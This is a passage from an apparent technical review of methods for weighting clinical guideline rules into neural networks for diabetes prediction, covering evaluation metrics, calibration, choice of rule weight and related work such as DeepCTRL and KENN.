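Relative accuracy ignores every patient whom the rules misclassify or do not cover. A program that classified every woman as diabetic except the 48 under rule 2 would have a relative accuracy of 1.00 and an ordinary accuracy of 41 percent. For this reason, Sirocchi and colleagues say that relative accuracy needs to be used alongside other measures.

Their published averages are enough to reconstruct most of the missing picture. The counts below could each be off by about one.

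| Women | Number | Data-only network right | Rule-weighted network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules right, diabetes | 152 | 133 | 145 |
| Rules right, healthy | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| No rule applies, diabetes | 116 | 28 | 40 |
| Rule wrong or no rule applies, healthy | 452 | 376 | 354 |
| All | 768 | 585 | 587 |

The rule-weighted network detects 24 more cases of diabetes than the data-only network and raises 22 more false alarms. Half of the additional cases are women whom no rule covers, so the weight clearly also affected predictions for women outside rule 1. Among the 568 women excluded from relative accuracy, the rule-weighted network classifies about ten fewer correctly.

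The 65 healthy women whom rule 1 wrongly flags deserve a count of their own, because a network that disagrees with the guideline about them is correcting it. In their journal paper, Sirocchi and colleagues discarded every prediction of a data-only network that contradicted a rule. This removed 5.5 percent of the predictions, or about 42 women. About 19 of them must be women whom the rules got right, since that is how many the data-only network loses in the table. The remaining 23 or so are healthy women whom rule 1 flagged and the network cleared. (The two figures come from separate training runs, but the rise in accuracy after the discarding, from 76.7 to 77.9 percent, implies nearly the same split.)

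When the data-only network contradicted the guideline, it was right 23 times and wrong 19 times. Relative accuracy reflects only the 19 errors. A hospital worried about liability may still care more about those errors, but it should see both numbers.

Relative accuracy is also somewhat circular, because the patients in its denominator are exactly those whose errors the rule-weighted loss multiplies by 1 + α. A rise on held-out patients shows that the weight's effect carries over to new women, but it is weak evidence that the network has become better for patients.

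### Explanation similarity

Two networks can give a woman the same answer for different reasons. Sirocchi and colleagues wanted to know which network's reasons looked more like the guideline's, so they proposed a second measure, explanation similarity. It works in five steps:

1. Train a small decision tree to imitate the network's predictions, and read each path through the tree as an if-then rule.
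2. Collect every threshold that appears in any of the rule sets, and cut each patient variable into intervals at those thresholds.
3. Turn each rule into a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every interval the rule allows. A variable that the rule does not mention gets a 1 everywhere.
4. For each patient, find the rule that applies to her in each rule set.
5. Compare the two rows, and average the result over all patients.

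Suppose the tree extracts the rule "glucose ≥ 140 → diabetes" from a network, and we compare it with rule 1. Together, the two rules have one threshold for BMI and two for glucose, which split BMI into two intervals and glucose into three, for a total of five.

| | BMI below 30 | BMI 30 or more | Glucose below 126 | Glucose 126 to 140 | Glucose 140 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
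| Extracted rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules apply to the woman with a BMI of 34 and a glucose of 150. The rows match in three of the five columns, so her similarity is 0.6. If the extracted rule had also required a BMI of at least 30, the rows would have matched in four columns and the similarity would have been 0.8.

This way of comparing rows is called XNOR similarity. The team also tried Jaccard, cosine and Dice similarity, which ignore columns where both rows have a 0. For this pair, Jaccard gives 0.50, and cosine and Dice both give 0.67.

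The rules extracted from the rule-weighted network, trained at α = 1.5, were closer to the clinical rules than those from the data-only network. The differences were statistically significant on all four measures and for trees with 2 to 12 rules. The result also held among women whom all the models predicted correctly, so it does not just repeat the gain in relative accuracy. The team also compared explanations within each set of 100 networks. With up to five rules, the two kinds of network were about equally consistent from one training run to the next, but with more rules the rule-weighted networks were more consistent.

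Sirocchi and colleagues call XNOR the most effective of the four measures because its differences were the most reliably significant. That is a poor reason to choose a measure, since it favours whichever one shows the hoped-for difference. Their better reason is that an interval a rule excludes is as informative as one it allows.

The score gives the narrow glucose interval from 126 to 140 as much weight as everything above 140, and the team plans to weight intervals by their length or by the number of patients in them. Adding a third rule set can also change the similarity of the first two. For example, a glucose threshold of 160 in the third set would split the table's last column in two, so the same pair of rules would match in four of six columns and their score would rise from 0.6 to 0.67. The rows also leave out each rule's conclusion, so a rule with the same conditions as rule 1 but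 the prediction "healthy" would match it perfectly.

The more basic limitation is that the score describes the tree, not the network. Fidelity is the share of patients for whom the two give the same answer. In the diabetes study it was above 0.85, so they could disagree on up to one woman in seven. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie) used the same extraction software on breast cancer data and warns that the extracted rules only approximate the network. The network had an accuracy of 0.94, and its 14 extracted rules had 0.89. Deleting three of the rules raised their accuracy to 0.92, so the same network can have several "explanations", and some of their rules may be useless or harmful.

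### A ROC area that equals balanced accuracy

A ranking measure should show whether the network has learned to distinguish diabetic from healthy patients or just predicts diabetes more often. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diabetic woman gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. AUC does not depend on the cutoff used to predict diabetes.

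The diabetes papers report ROC area, but the values look wrong because they almost all match balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of diabetic women detected, and specificity, the share of healthy women cleared. Both measures are 0.724 for the data-only network and 0.747 for the rule-weighted network, and the p-values for the two measures are also identical. In the journal paper, the two measures agree to three decimals for 15 of the 16 models, including decision trees and random forests.

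This is what happens when a program computes the area from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities. Let s be the sensitivity and c the specificity. The diabetic woman ranks above the healthy one only if the network gets both right, which has probability s·c. They tie if both get "diabetes", with probability s(1 − c), or both get "healthy", with probability (1 − s)c. Counting ties as half,

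s·c + ½[s(1 − c) + (1 − s)c] = ½(s + c)

which is the balanced accuracy. The explanation is an inference, but Sirocchi and colleagues published their code for both papers, so anyone can check whether the ROC function receives probabilities or rounded answers.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical prediction models on ten datasets, including the Pima data. On the Pima data, ordinary logistic regression and CatBoost, a tree-based method, both reached a ROC area of 0.84, which gives an idea of what the real figure might be.

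If the inference is right, the significant gain in ROC area is the gain in balanced accuracy reported a second time. Lowering the cutoff can raise balanced accuracy without improving the ranking, so it is unclear whether the rules helped the diabetes network rank women better.

A developer should compute the area under the curve separately for the women under rule 1 and for those whom no rule covers, because a single area for all 768 women can fall even when the ranking within each group is unchanged. At α = 1.5, it falls because the ideal rule-weighted network gives a covered woman with an actual risk of 40 percent a prediction of 0.63, which ranks her above an uncovered woman whose risk is 55 percent.

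### Comparison models

A single data-only network with a cutoff of 0.5 is too weak a comparison, because much simpler changes could produce the same gains. Four more comparisons would make the test informative.

The rule program itself is the easiest baseline to compute. If it treats N/A as "healthy", it is right for 76.4 percent of the women, against 76.2 percent for the data-only network and 76.5 percent for the rule-weighted one. Its relative accuracy is 1.00 by definition. A network has to offer something the rule program doesn't, such as useful risk estimates for the 503 women whom no rule covers.

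The next comparison is with the data-only network, using a lower cutoff for women under rule 1. At α = 1.5 the matching cutoff is 0.29, as derived earlier. If this network reaches the same relative accuracy with no more false alarms, the special loss has added only convenience.

Comparison with a class-weighted network, which gives every diabetic woman extra weight whether or not a rule covers her, tests whether the guideline itself matters. Most of the women whom the rules get right are diabetic, so the rule-weighted loss also increases the diabetic women's share of the total weight. At α = 1.5, the total weight of the diabetic women rises from 268 to 496, and that of the healthy women from 500 to 572. A class-weighted network gives the two groups the same shares if each diabetic woman counts about 1.6 times as much as each healthy woman.

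Sirocchi and colleagues did not train such a network, but their journal paper includes something similar: random forests with class weights that balance the two outcomes. The forest without medical knowledge had a sensitivity of 0.680, an accuracy of 0.762 and a balanced accuracy of 0.743, compared with 0.689, 0.765 and 0.747 for the rule-weighted network. A forest is a different kind of model, and its relative accuracy is unknown. Still, on the ordinary measures, weighting by the guideline did no visibly better than a generic correction for the rarer outcome.

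The last comparison is with a network whose training gives extra weight to 200 randomly chosen women, diabetic and healthy in the same proportions as the 200 the rules pick. It would separate the effect of the rules' choice of women from the effect of giving extra weight to a random group with the same mix.

### Calibration inside and outside the rules

The rule-weighted loss should raise the predicted risks of women under rule 1 by a known amount and leave those of uncovered women unchanged. The calibration intercept can test both. It is the constant to add to every score z to make the predicted number of cases match the actual number. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. With α = 1.5, the expected intercept is −log(2.5), or −0.92, for women under rule 1 and 0 for uncovered women. A clearly negative intercept for uncovered women measures how much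 the weighting has raised their predicted risks too.

No one seems to have published these two numbers for a rule-weighted network, but there is good evidence from rebalancing, the related practice described earlier. If a fraction π of patients have the disease and developers make both outcomes equally common in the training data, the intercept should shift to log(π / (1 − π)). *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports values close to this, and so do Andersen and colleagues for two of the datasets they used.

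| Data and model | Share with the outcome | Intercept without rebalancing | Expected after rebalancing | Measured after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours, logistic regression | 19% | 0.05 to 0.06 | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Pima, logistic regression | 35% | 0.03 | −0.62 | −0.61 to −0.67 |
| US health survey, neural network | 14% | −0.09 | −1.82 | −1.47 to −1.83 |

The distortion is easy to overlook because it barely changes the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. In the Pima data, rebalancing raised the score from 0.158 to 0.166–0.168, but an intercept of −0.61 means that a woman with an actual risk of 35 percent gets a prediction of about 50 percent.

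Rebalancing did not systematically improve the ROC area across the ten datasets, and it generally made calibration worse. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and adjusting the cutoff afterwards. They tested only full rebalancing and note that milder ratios might distort less.

A single calibration intercept for the whole dataset would mix the women under rule 1 with the much larger uncovered group and could look only mildly wrong. The developer should therefore draw a separate calibration curve for each group, plotting predicted risk against the share of women who became diabetic. Each test fold has only about 22 women under rule 1, so the rule 1 curve has to pool the held-out predictions from all ten folds. With 217 women, the uncertainty around a rate of 70 percent is about six points either way, small enough to distinguish it from the 85 percent that the loss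 rewards. Rule 2 can't be used for this comparison, because none of its 48 women became diabetic.

The calibration slope also needs checking. It is the factor by which the scores must be multiplied to match reality, and a value below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Correcting the intercept, which subtracts a constant from the scores, can't repair the slope. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 kinds of dataset and trained several types of model, including random forests and support vector machines. Correcting the intercept after training removed the average overestimate but left the slope unchanged, and the rebalanced models were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data. Refitting the slope as well can help. In a study of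 allergic rhinitis in children, *Leveraging machine learning models to forecast pediatric allergic rhinitis exacerbation risk*, this moved the slope of a class-weighted model from 0.89 to 0.97.

Hospitals that act on a yes-or-no answer can combine detections and false alarms into one figure, the net benefit. For a cutoff t chosen on clinical grounds, it is

net benefit = (true positives − t/(1 − t) × false positives) / all patients

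At a cutoff of 2/7, or about 0.29, each detected case is worth 2.5 false alarms. With this weighting, the rule-weighted network scores 0.19, the data-only network 0.17 and the rule program 0.16, while treating every woman as diabetic scores 0.09. The comparison favors the rule-weighted network because the data-only network's predictions used a cutoff of 0.5, which gives a detected case and a false alarm equal weight. At 0.29 the data-only network would detect more cases, and its score would have to be recalculated from its raw probabilities to determine whether the guideline still provides any advantage.

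## Choosing how strongly the guideline counts

The comparisons so far used a single rule weight, α = 1.5, which was one of eight values that Sirocchi and colleagues tried. In another study they used α = 3. These two studies seem to contain all the published evidence on how the diabetes networks change as the weight grows.

### The networks at α = 1.5 and α = 3

Both studies appeared in 2024 and used the same data, rules, type of network and cross-validation. Sirocchi and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5 and trained for 25 passes through the data, compared with 24 in their journal paper. Each study trained its own data-only network, and the two were almost identical, so the columns below are fairly comparable. The counts in the last two rows are reconstructed from the published averages and could be off by one or two.

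| | Data-only | α = 1.5 | p-value | Data-only, journal paper | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.408 | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.724 | 0.747 | 0.045 | 0.725 | 0.747 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 0.599 | 0.689 | 0.001 | 0.597 | 0.721 |
| Precision | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.046 | 0.690 | 0.632 |
| F1, averaged over both outcomes | 0.729 | 0.743 | 0.139 | 0.730 | 0.737 |
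| Matthews correlation | 0.466 | 0.491 | 0.153 | 0.469 | 0.482 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Cases detected, of 268 | 161 | 185 | | 160 | 193 |
| False alarms, of 500 | 76 | 98 | | 73 | 114 |

(The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 and summarises how well yes-or-no predictions match the outcomes.)

At α = 3, sensitivity was significantly higher and precision significantly lower, but the one-point drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The standard scores peaked at α between 1 and 1.5. Accuracy and the Matthews correlation then declined, while balanced accuracy levelled off. Above α = 2, accuracy fell below that of the data-only network. Relative accuracy kept rising, but most of its gain came early, and raising α from 1.5 to 3 added at most about one point.

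The counts explain the shape of these curves. The data-only network misses 40 percent of the diabetic women, so a moderate push towards predicting diabetes finds 24 more cases. It also adds 22 false alarms, so accuracy hardly changes. At α = 3 the network finds 33 more cases than the data-only network but raises 41 more false alarms. The additional weight therefore adds about 9 cases and 19 false alarms, or two false alarms per case. Accuracy falls because it treats both errors as equally bad.

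As the random forests suggested, the gain in sensitivity doesn't depend on the guideline. In September 2024, Sirocchi and Montagna trained a class-weighted neural network on the same data without any rules. It reached a sensitivity of 0.746 and an accuracy of 0.752, compared with 0.721 and 0.754 for the rule-weighted network at α = 3. The two networks differ in size and in how long they trained, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a hospital that only wants to detect more cases can leave the guideline out. The argument for the rule weight depends on relative accuracy, and nobody seems to have published that figure for a class-weighted network.

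There is no direct replication either. The closest follow-up is *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Supporting Chronic Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring* (Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the diabetes studies. It uses medical datasets to test a method of injecting rules into models, and reports improvements in several clinically relevant measures. But it was designed to test rule injection in general, not to repeat the experiment with α.

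### What full adherence costs

How much accuracy would a hospital lose if its network always gave the guideline's answer to covered patients? The predictions for everyone else would stay the same, so only the covered patients matter:

cost in accuracy = coverage × (network's accuracy on covered patients − rule's accuracy on them)

Rule 1 covers 217 of the 768 women, or 28 percent, and is right for 70 percent of them. A network that is right for 75 percent of these women would lose 0.28 × 5 = 1.4 percentage points of overall accuracy by following the rule, or about 11 women. Following rule 2 would not lower accuracy, because the rule and the network are both right about all 48 women it covers.

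The real data-only network is less than 75 percent accurate on the women under rule 1. The counts in the previous section imply that it correctly classifies about 133 of the diabetic women and about 23 of the healthy ones, or 156 of 217 (72 percent). Full adherence would lower its accuracy by about half a point.

This matches the earlier count of disagreements, in which the network was right 23 times and the guideline 19 times, which is close to what chance would produce. On this dataset, any accuracy lost by following the guideline fully is too small to distinguish from zero.

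A developer can do this count with a network trained only on data and the rule program, before training any network with the guideline in its loss. The developer should repeat the count whenever the network improves, because the rule does not improve with it. A network that was right for 85 percent of the women to whom rule 1 applies would lose 4.2 points of accuracy by following the rule.

The formula prices adherence as if it affected only covered women, and the rule-weighted loss doesn't work that way. At α = 3 the network got about 8 fewer women right than its data-only counterpart, twice the cost of full adherence, although it still missed about 3 percent of the guideline's correct answers. The data-only network had cleared only about 23 healthy women under rule 1, so those women can explain at most 23 of the 41 additional false alarms. The other 18 or more are women no rule covers.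 (About 20 of the 33 additional cases are too, so the spillover was not all harmful.)

### Choosing α without looking at the test results

Sirocchi and colleagues chose α = 1.5 because the standard scores were best around that value and relative accuracy had improved. They based this choice on a curve averaged over the same 100 test folds that supplied the figures in the table, and they describe no separate data for choosing α. The results at α = 1.5 are therefore somewhat optimistic.

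The accuracy gain of 0.003 has a p-value of 0.408, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.0036. If all eight values of α had no effect on accuracy and their results were independent, the best of the eight would still appear about 0.005 more accurate than the data-only network. Results for neighbouring values are correlated, so the real figure is smaller, but picking the best value could easily produce a gain of 0.003. The nine-point gain in sensitivity is far too large to be explained by picking the best value. The α = 3 result avoids this problem because Sirocchi and colleagues chose that value arbitrarily.

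Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. For each of the ten outer folds, the developer sets aside the test women, splits the remaining 691 into five inner folds, and uses those to choose α. The developer then trains a new network with that α on all 691 women and scores it once on the test women. With eight candidate values, this takes 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 training runs plus 10 final ones, which is practical for networks this small. Sirocchi and Montagna used ten outer and five inner folds in this way to choose their models' settings, but their comparison doesn't include the rule-weighted loss.

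The developer still needs a criterion for choosing α in the inner folds. Maximising accuracy would give an α of about 1 to 1.5, and maximising relative accuracy would probably give the largest value tested. A workable criterion combines the two, for example by taking the smallest α that reaches a relative accuracy of 0.95. Each inner fold has only about 36 women whom the rules classify correctly, so the developer should pool the five folds before applying the criterion.

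*Metric-Optimized Example Weights* (2018) gives some theoretical support for starting from the measure. It proves that, for suitable measures, there is a set of patient weights for which training on the weighted loss yields the best possible model by that measure. The proof requires the loss to be strictly convex in the model's parameters, which neural network losses are not. The weights can also differ from patient to patient, whereas α is a single number for all patients the guideline gets right, so even the best α may perform much worse than the best weighting.

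### Setting a target instead of a weight

A hospital is more likely to know how the network should perform than what the weight α should be. For example, it might require the network to be correct on 95 percent of the cases the guideline gets right. Constrained training takes this requirement as input and finds α during training.

The rule-weighted loss almost has this form already. Averaged over all patients, it equals the ordinary loss plus α times the loss of the women whom the guideline gets right. This is what the method of Lagrange multipliers produces for the problem "minimise the ordinary loss, but keep the loss of these women below a limit ε", with α as the multiplier. Instead of fixing α, the program can adjust it during training:

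new α = α + step size × (these women's average loss − ε), but never below zero

Suppose the limit ε is 0.20, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.82 on the correct answer. If the women's average loss is 0.35 and the step size is 2, α goes up by 2 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.3. When their loss has dropped to 0.15, α goes down by 0.1. α settles at the value where the network just meets the limit. The limit applies to the loss because a count of yes-or-no answers has no gradient, so the developer still has to check which ε gives the 95 percent.

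Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue for this approach whenever a requirement is not negotiable. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84 percent at the target, against 74 percent for the closest fixed coefficient. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that works, but point out that every trial in such a search is a full training run, while adjusting the multiplier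 made a run only about 5 percent slower.

They also give a small example in which no search over coefficients would help. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) being at most ε. The solution is where sin(x) equals ε. But with a fixed coefficient c, the sum cos(x) + c · sin(x) is always smallest at one of the two ends. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the penalty has no effect, and when c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin(x) is lower than it needs to be. Training a neural network is not a convex problem either, so a moderate degree of adherence may be out of reach for any fixed λ.

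It is less clear whether a guideline rule should be imposed as a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements, and a rule that is wrong for 30 percent of its patients is a poor candidate for a strict requirement. It would be better to require the network to keep 95 percent of the guideline's correct answers, because that requirement doesn't apply to patients for whom the guideline is wrong.

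Meeting the limit on the training records doesn't guarantee meeting it on new patients. The problem is worse for a large network, which can memorise the women it trains on. Their loss then falls below ε whatever the guideline contributes, and α drifts back to zero. Updating α on women held out of training would avoid this, but with only 768 records, it would take patients needed for training.

### Letting the records set the strength

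Training could also learn the strength λ along with the network's other parameters. However, the penalty is never negative, so training could reduce the total loss just by setting λ to zero. *You Only Train Once* (Sakaridis, 2025) avoids this by passing the loss weights through a softmax, which keeps them all positive. In tests on 3D estimation and image segmentation, one training run with learned weights consistently beat the best model from a grid search. But in those tasks every part of the loss serves the same goal. The strength of a guideline also reflects how much the hospital values continuity, and the patient records contain no information about that.

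Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN) learn a separate confidence for each rule. As *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020) describes, an ordinary network computes its scores, and a final layer then adjusts them to better satisfy each rule. The size of the adjustment depends on the rule's positive weight w, which is learned with the rest of the network. At w = 0 the rule has no influence. Daniele and Serafini (2022) report in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains* that the network therefore learns to ignore a rule that the training data contradict, and that it matched or beat two related methods with much less training time.

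Rule 1's conditions come straight from the record, so the final layer in effect adds w to the score of every woman the rule covers. If the network underneath gives these women an average risk of 0.60 and 70 percent of them become diabetic, w should be about 0.44, which moves 0.60 to 0.70. If the network already predicts 0.70, the best w is zero. If only 40 percent of the women became diabetic, the best w would be negative, which KENN doesn't allow, so w would end up at zero.

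The learned confidence thus measures how much the rule adds to the records. It protects well against wrong rules, and the predictions still reflect the records. But it does little for continuity of care, because the rule has no effect when the network fits the records well and still contradicts the guideline. When Sirocchi and Montagna built the two diabetes rules into a network's structure, they instead kept the weights of the rule modules fixed, so that every rule would count equally whatever the data showed.

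### Changing the strength after training

All these methods fix the strength by the end of training, so a hospital that later wants a different balance has to train again. In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) designed DeepCTRL, a network whose user can change the strength at any time. They call the control value α, but it is written s here because it is unrelated to the rule weight.

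DeepCTRL processes each patient twice. A data encoder, a small network of its own, turns the patient's values into one list of numbers, and a rule encoder turns them into another. The program multiplies the rule encoder's list by s and the data encoder's list by 1 − s, joins the two, and passes the result to a final block that makes the prediction. The loss uses the same s:

loss = s · L(rule) + (1 − s) · ρ · L(data)

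The constant ρ is the ratio of the two losses before training starts, and it stops the larger one from dominating. For each batch, the program draws a new random s between 0 and 1. About four in five draws lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so that each encoder specialises. Spreading the draws evenly worked worse. After training, the user picks s, from 0 (data alone) to 1 (rule alone).

#### The pendulum and the shop

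The first test was to predict the movement of a double pendulum with friction, under the rule that its energy cannot increase. DeepCTRL's predictions were more accurate than a data-only network's and obeyed the rule more often. To get more than 90 percent of predictions to obey the rule on the validation data, the team had to set s above 0.6. With the same setting, 80.2 percent obeyed it on the test data, compared with 71.6 percent for a network with a fixed λ chosen to meet the same target. Both fell well short of 90 percent, so anyone choosing a setting on validation data should aim for well above the adherence they need.

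Seo and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian method, a form of constrained training. The version they selected for the highest adherence on the validation data followed the rule in only 50 percent of its test predictions. In a second experiment, on shop sales, they attribute a marked loss of accuracy in one product group to an unstable multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that multipliers can oscillate and recommend damping them, which adds settings to tune.

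The rule in the sales experiment, that raising a price lowers sales, often fails. The team grouped products by how strongly prices and sales moved in opposite directions. DeepCTRL beat the data-only network in the two groups where this link was stronger and lost to it in the group where the link was weakest. The best s increased with the strength of the link. When the team applied a trained model to products whose sales rose with their prices, the best s was 0. The best s can therefore serve as a rough measure of how well a rule holds for a given population.

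#### Patients with heart disease

For their medical test, Seo and colleagues used the 70,000 cardiovascular records that Zhang and colleagues later used for their penalty on the direction of an effect. The rule required predicted risk to rise with systolic blood pressure. Patients counted as "usual" if they had disease and a systolic pressure above 129.5, or no disease and a pressure below it. Seo and colleagues then built four populations with different shares of usual patients and trained only on the first.

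| Population | Usual patients | Best s |
|---|---|---|
| Training population | 30% | 0; the data-only network was better at every s |
| Target 1 | 77% | 1 or higher |
| Target 2 | 50% | between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 40% | about 0.5 |

In target 1, the error kept falling up to s = 1.4, beyond the range used in training. So a model from a hospital with unusual patients became more accurate elsewhere when the user increased the rule's strength, without retraining.

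The result is encouraging, but the experiment's design contributed to it. A training population in which 70 percent of patients contradict the link between blood pressure and heart disease is hard to imagine outside an experiment. The new hospital also has to find its best s, which normally requires patients with known outcomes. For the pendulum, Seo and colleagues avoided this requirement by using the adherence rate. The best setting on the validation data produced about 60 percent adherence, and the setting that gave 60 percent on the test data was also the most accurate there. But this method works reliably only if the rule holds equally often in both datasets, and the heart experiment varied how often it held.

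#### Simpler controls

In 2020 Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed training one network for a family of losses by giving it the loss setting as an extra input. *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024) and *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) apply this to losses for rare outcomes. The training program draws a setting at random, uses it in the loss, and feeds it to the network, where extra layers use it to adjust the internal values. For the diabetes rules, the program could draw α between 0 and 4 for every batch, and one network would replace eight. Seo and colleagues tried the simplest version, adding s to the list of inputs, and found no improvement over their two encoders.

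The rule-weighted loss may not need a special network, because changing the weight α only changes the shift of log(1 + α) in the score. To convert a network trained at α = 1.5 to α = 3, the program adds log(4/2.5) = 0.47 to the score of a woman under rule 1, which raises a prediction of 0.45 to 0.57. *VX-One* (2026), a system for sorting security alerts, uses the same arithmetic in reverse, training one of its outputs with class weights and subtracting their logarithm from the scores before calibrating them. Like the calibration correction, adjusting scores this way works only to the extent that the network has learned the full shift.

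Recent engineering work makes the adjustment automatic. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) keeps a trained controller's parameters fixed and changes the strength of the constraints at each step, depending on whether the controller's proposed actions satisfy them. A clinic can't use this method directly, because a broken constraint can be detected immediately, while it can take up to five years to find out whether a diabetes prediction was right. Adherence to the guideline could be checked immediately, but adjusting the strength on that basis alone would increase it even where the guideline is wrong.

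### Who should choose

Choosing α is partly a medical decision because α sets how many false alarms one missed case is worth. Sirocchi and colleagues argue for leaning towards detection because a positive result usually leads to a more precise test, while a negative one leads to no follow-up. This supports a weight above zero but doesn't determine its size, and they list tuning this balance as one of the field's two main open problems.

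The number depends on things a developer has no special knowledge of, such as the cost of a repeat glucose test, the worry it causes, how many appointments the clinic has, and the harm to an undiagnosed woman in the years before someone notices. Clinicians and, ideally, patients should settle it, and they can do so by looking at the counts of cases found and false alarms, without discussing α. Making the data-only network follow rule 1 without exception finds 19 more cases for 23 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed case is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Most doctors would probably accept that. Going from α = 1.5 to α = 3 is worthwhile only if a missed case is at least twice as bad as a false alarm.

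Clinicians should state their choice as an exchange rate or a target and leave α to the developer, because the effect of a given α depends on the network's size and training time. Ramirez and colleagues add that lowering a coefficient weakens a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas others can check and contest a written target.

The example plan in the previous section required a relative accuracy above 0.95 with at most 20 more false alarms than a data-only network. At α = 1.5 the diabetes network reaches 0.965 but raises about 22 more false alarms, slightly exceeding the limit. A developer following the plan would have to try a smaller weight or ask the clinicians whether two more repeat tests are acceptable.

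## Scarce data, wrong rules and labels that follow the guideline

A rule weight or penalty that works on one dataset can be useless or harmful on another. Its effect depends on how many patients the network learns from, whether the rule is right for them, and how the outcomes in their records were labeled.

### How many patients a rule can replace

Rules should help most when records are few, and a short calculation shows roughly how few. Consider n similar women under rule 1 whose true risk of diabetes is η. A data-only network that gives them all one prediction settles on the share who became diabetic. That share misses η by chance, with an average squared error of η(1 − η)/n. The rule penalty divides this chance error by (1 + λ)², but it also makes the prediction too high by λ(1 − η)/(1 + λ) on average. The penalty therefore gives the more accurate risk only while

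n < (1 + 2/λ) · η / (1 − η)

For rule 1, with η = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces the typical error only below a limit of about 12 women. With five women, the error is 20 percentage points without the penalty and 17 with it. With 50 women, it is 6 points without the penalty and 11 with it. If the rule were right for 90 percent of the women it covers, the limit would rise to 45.

The formula counts women who are alike in every input the network uses, so a dataset of several hundred may still contain only a few of each kind. This fits the earlier cardiovascular experiment, in which three rules raised accuracy by 12 points with seven training patients and hardly at all with 700.

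Keeping λ fixed as a dataset grows is a mistake, though. The penalty works like adding λ imaginary diabetic women for every real one, so their share of the data never shrinks. A developer can instead fix the number of imaginary women at m and set λ = m/n. With m = 3, the rule strongly affects the prediction for a group of five, but for the 217 women under rule 1 it moves the prediction only from 0.700 to 0.705.

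The rule-weighted loss doesn't have this benefit because it only reweights existing records. If the only three women of a certain kind happened to stay healthy, their records push the predicted risk towards 0 at any α. Scarce data is therefore a reason to use the penalty, but a fairly weak reason to use the weighted loss.

### Nineteen patients

Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026), in *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, trained a shallow network to recognise cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, using several types of MRI scan from 19 patients. They added clinical knowledge in three ways. First, they used it to choose the network's input measurements, instead of using radiomics, in which software computes many numerical features from each image. Second, they wrote clinical rules in DL2, the system that turns comparisons into penalties, and added them to the loss.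 Third, they used the same rules for adversarial training, which alters the inputs to provoke errors.

Choosing the measurements helped consistently, while the DL2 loss and the adversarial training brought small gains that varied widely across folds. With 19 patients, a five-fold split would leave three or four in each test group, so a single patient's scan would change a fold's accuracy by at least 25 points and could account for a small average gain.

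The difference between the methods makes sense because removing inputs leaves the network with fewer weights to learn, which matters a great deal with 19 patients, while a rule in the loss leaves all the weights in place. The Pima data have many patients and only eight inputs, and the choice of inputs hardly matters there. When Sirocchi and colleagues dropped skin thickness because a medical diagram linked it to diabetes only through obesity, the accuracy of their random forests rose from 0.762 to 0.770, which was not significant.

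### Deleting and damaging records

Sirocchi and colleagues also tested models on random subsets of 200 Pima women. A data-only network did significantly worse on every measure, while a system that combined the network's answer with the rules' answer after training stayed stable. The rules cover about a third of the women and need no training data, so a system that uses them directly is almost guaranteed to hold up for that third. This experiment didn't test the rule-weighted loss, and nobody seems to have published the same test for it.

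*Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning* (Magnini, 2026) compared three ways of adding rules on three datasets, with 30 runs each. KBANN and KINS build the rules into the network's structure. KILL uses them to guide training without changing the structure, so it is the closest of the three to a rule penalty.

| Data | Records | Data-only accuracy | KBANN | KINS | KILL |
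|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | 699 | 94.53% | 95.45% | 94.29% | 94.63% |
| DNA sequences | 3,190 | 93.91% | 92.84% | 93.70% | 94.02% |
| US census incomes | 48,842 | 84.63% | 84.78% | 84.77% | 84.81% |

Magnini concludes that networks with rules generally need less data for similar accuracy. The evidence is a data-efficiency score, which multiplies the number of training passes by the size of the data and divides by the accuracy. If two networks train on the same records for the same number of passes, the score reflects only the difference in accuracy. On the biopsy and DNA data, the published scores are almost proportional to that difference, so they can't show how a network would perform with fewer patients.

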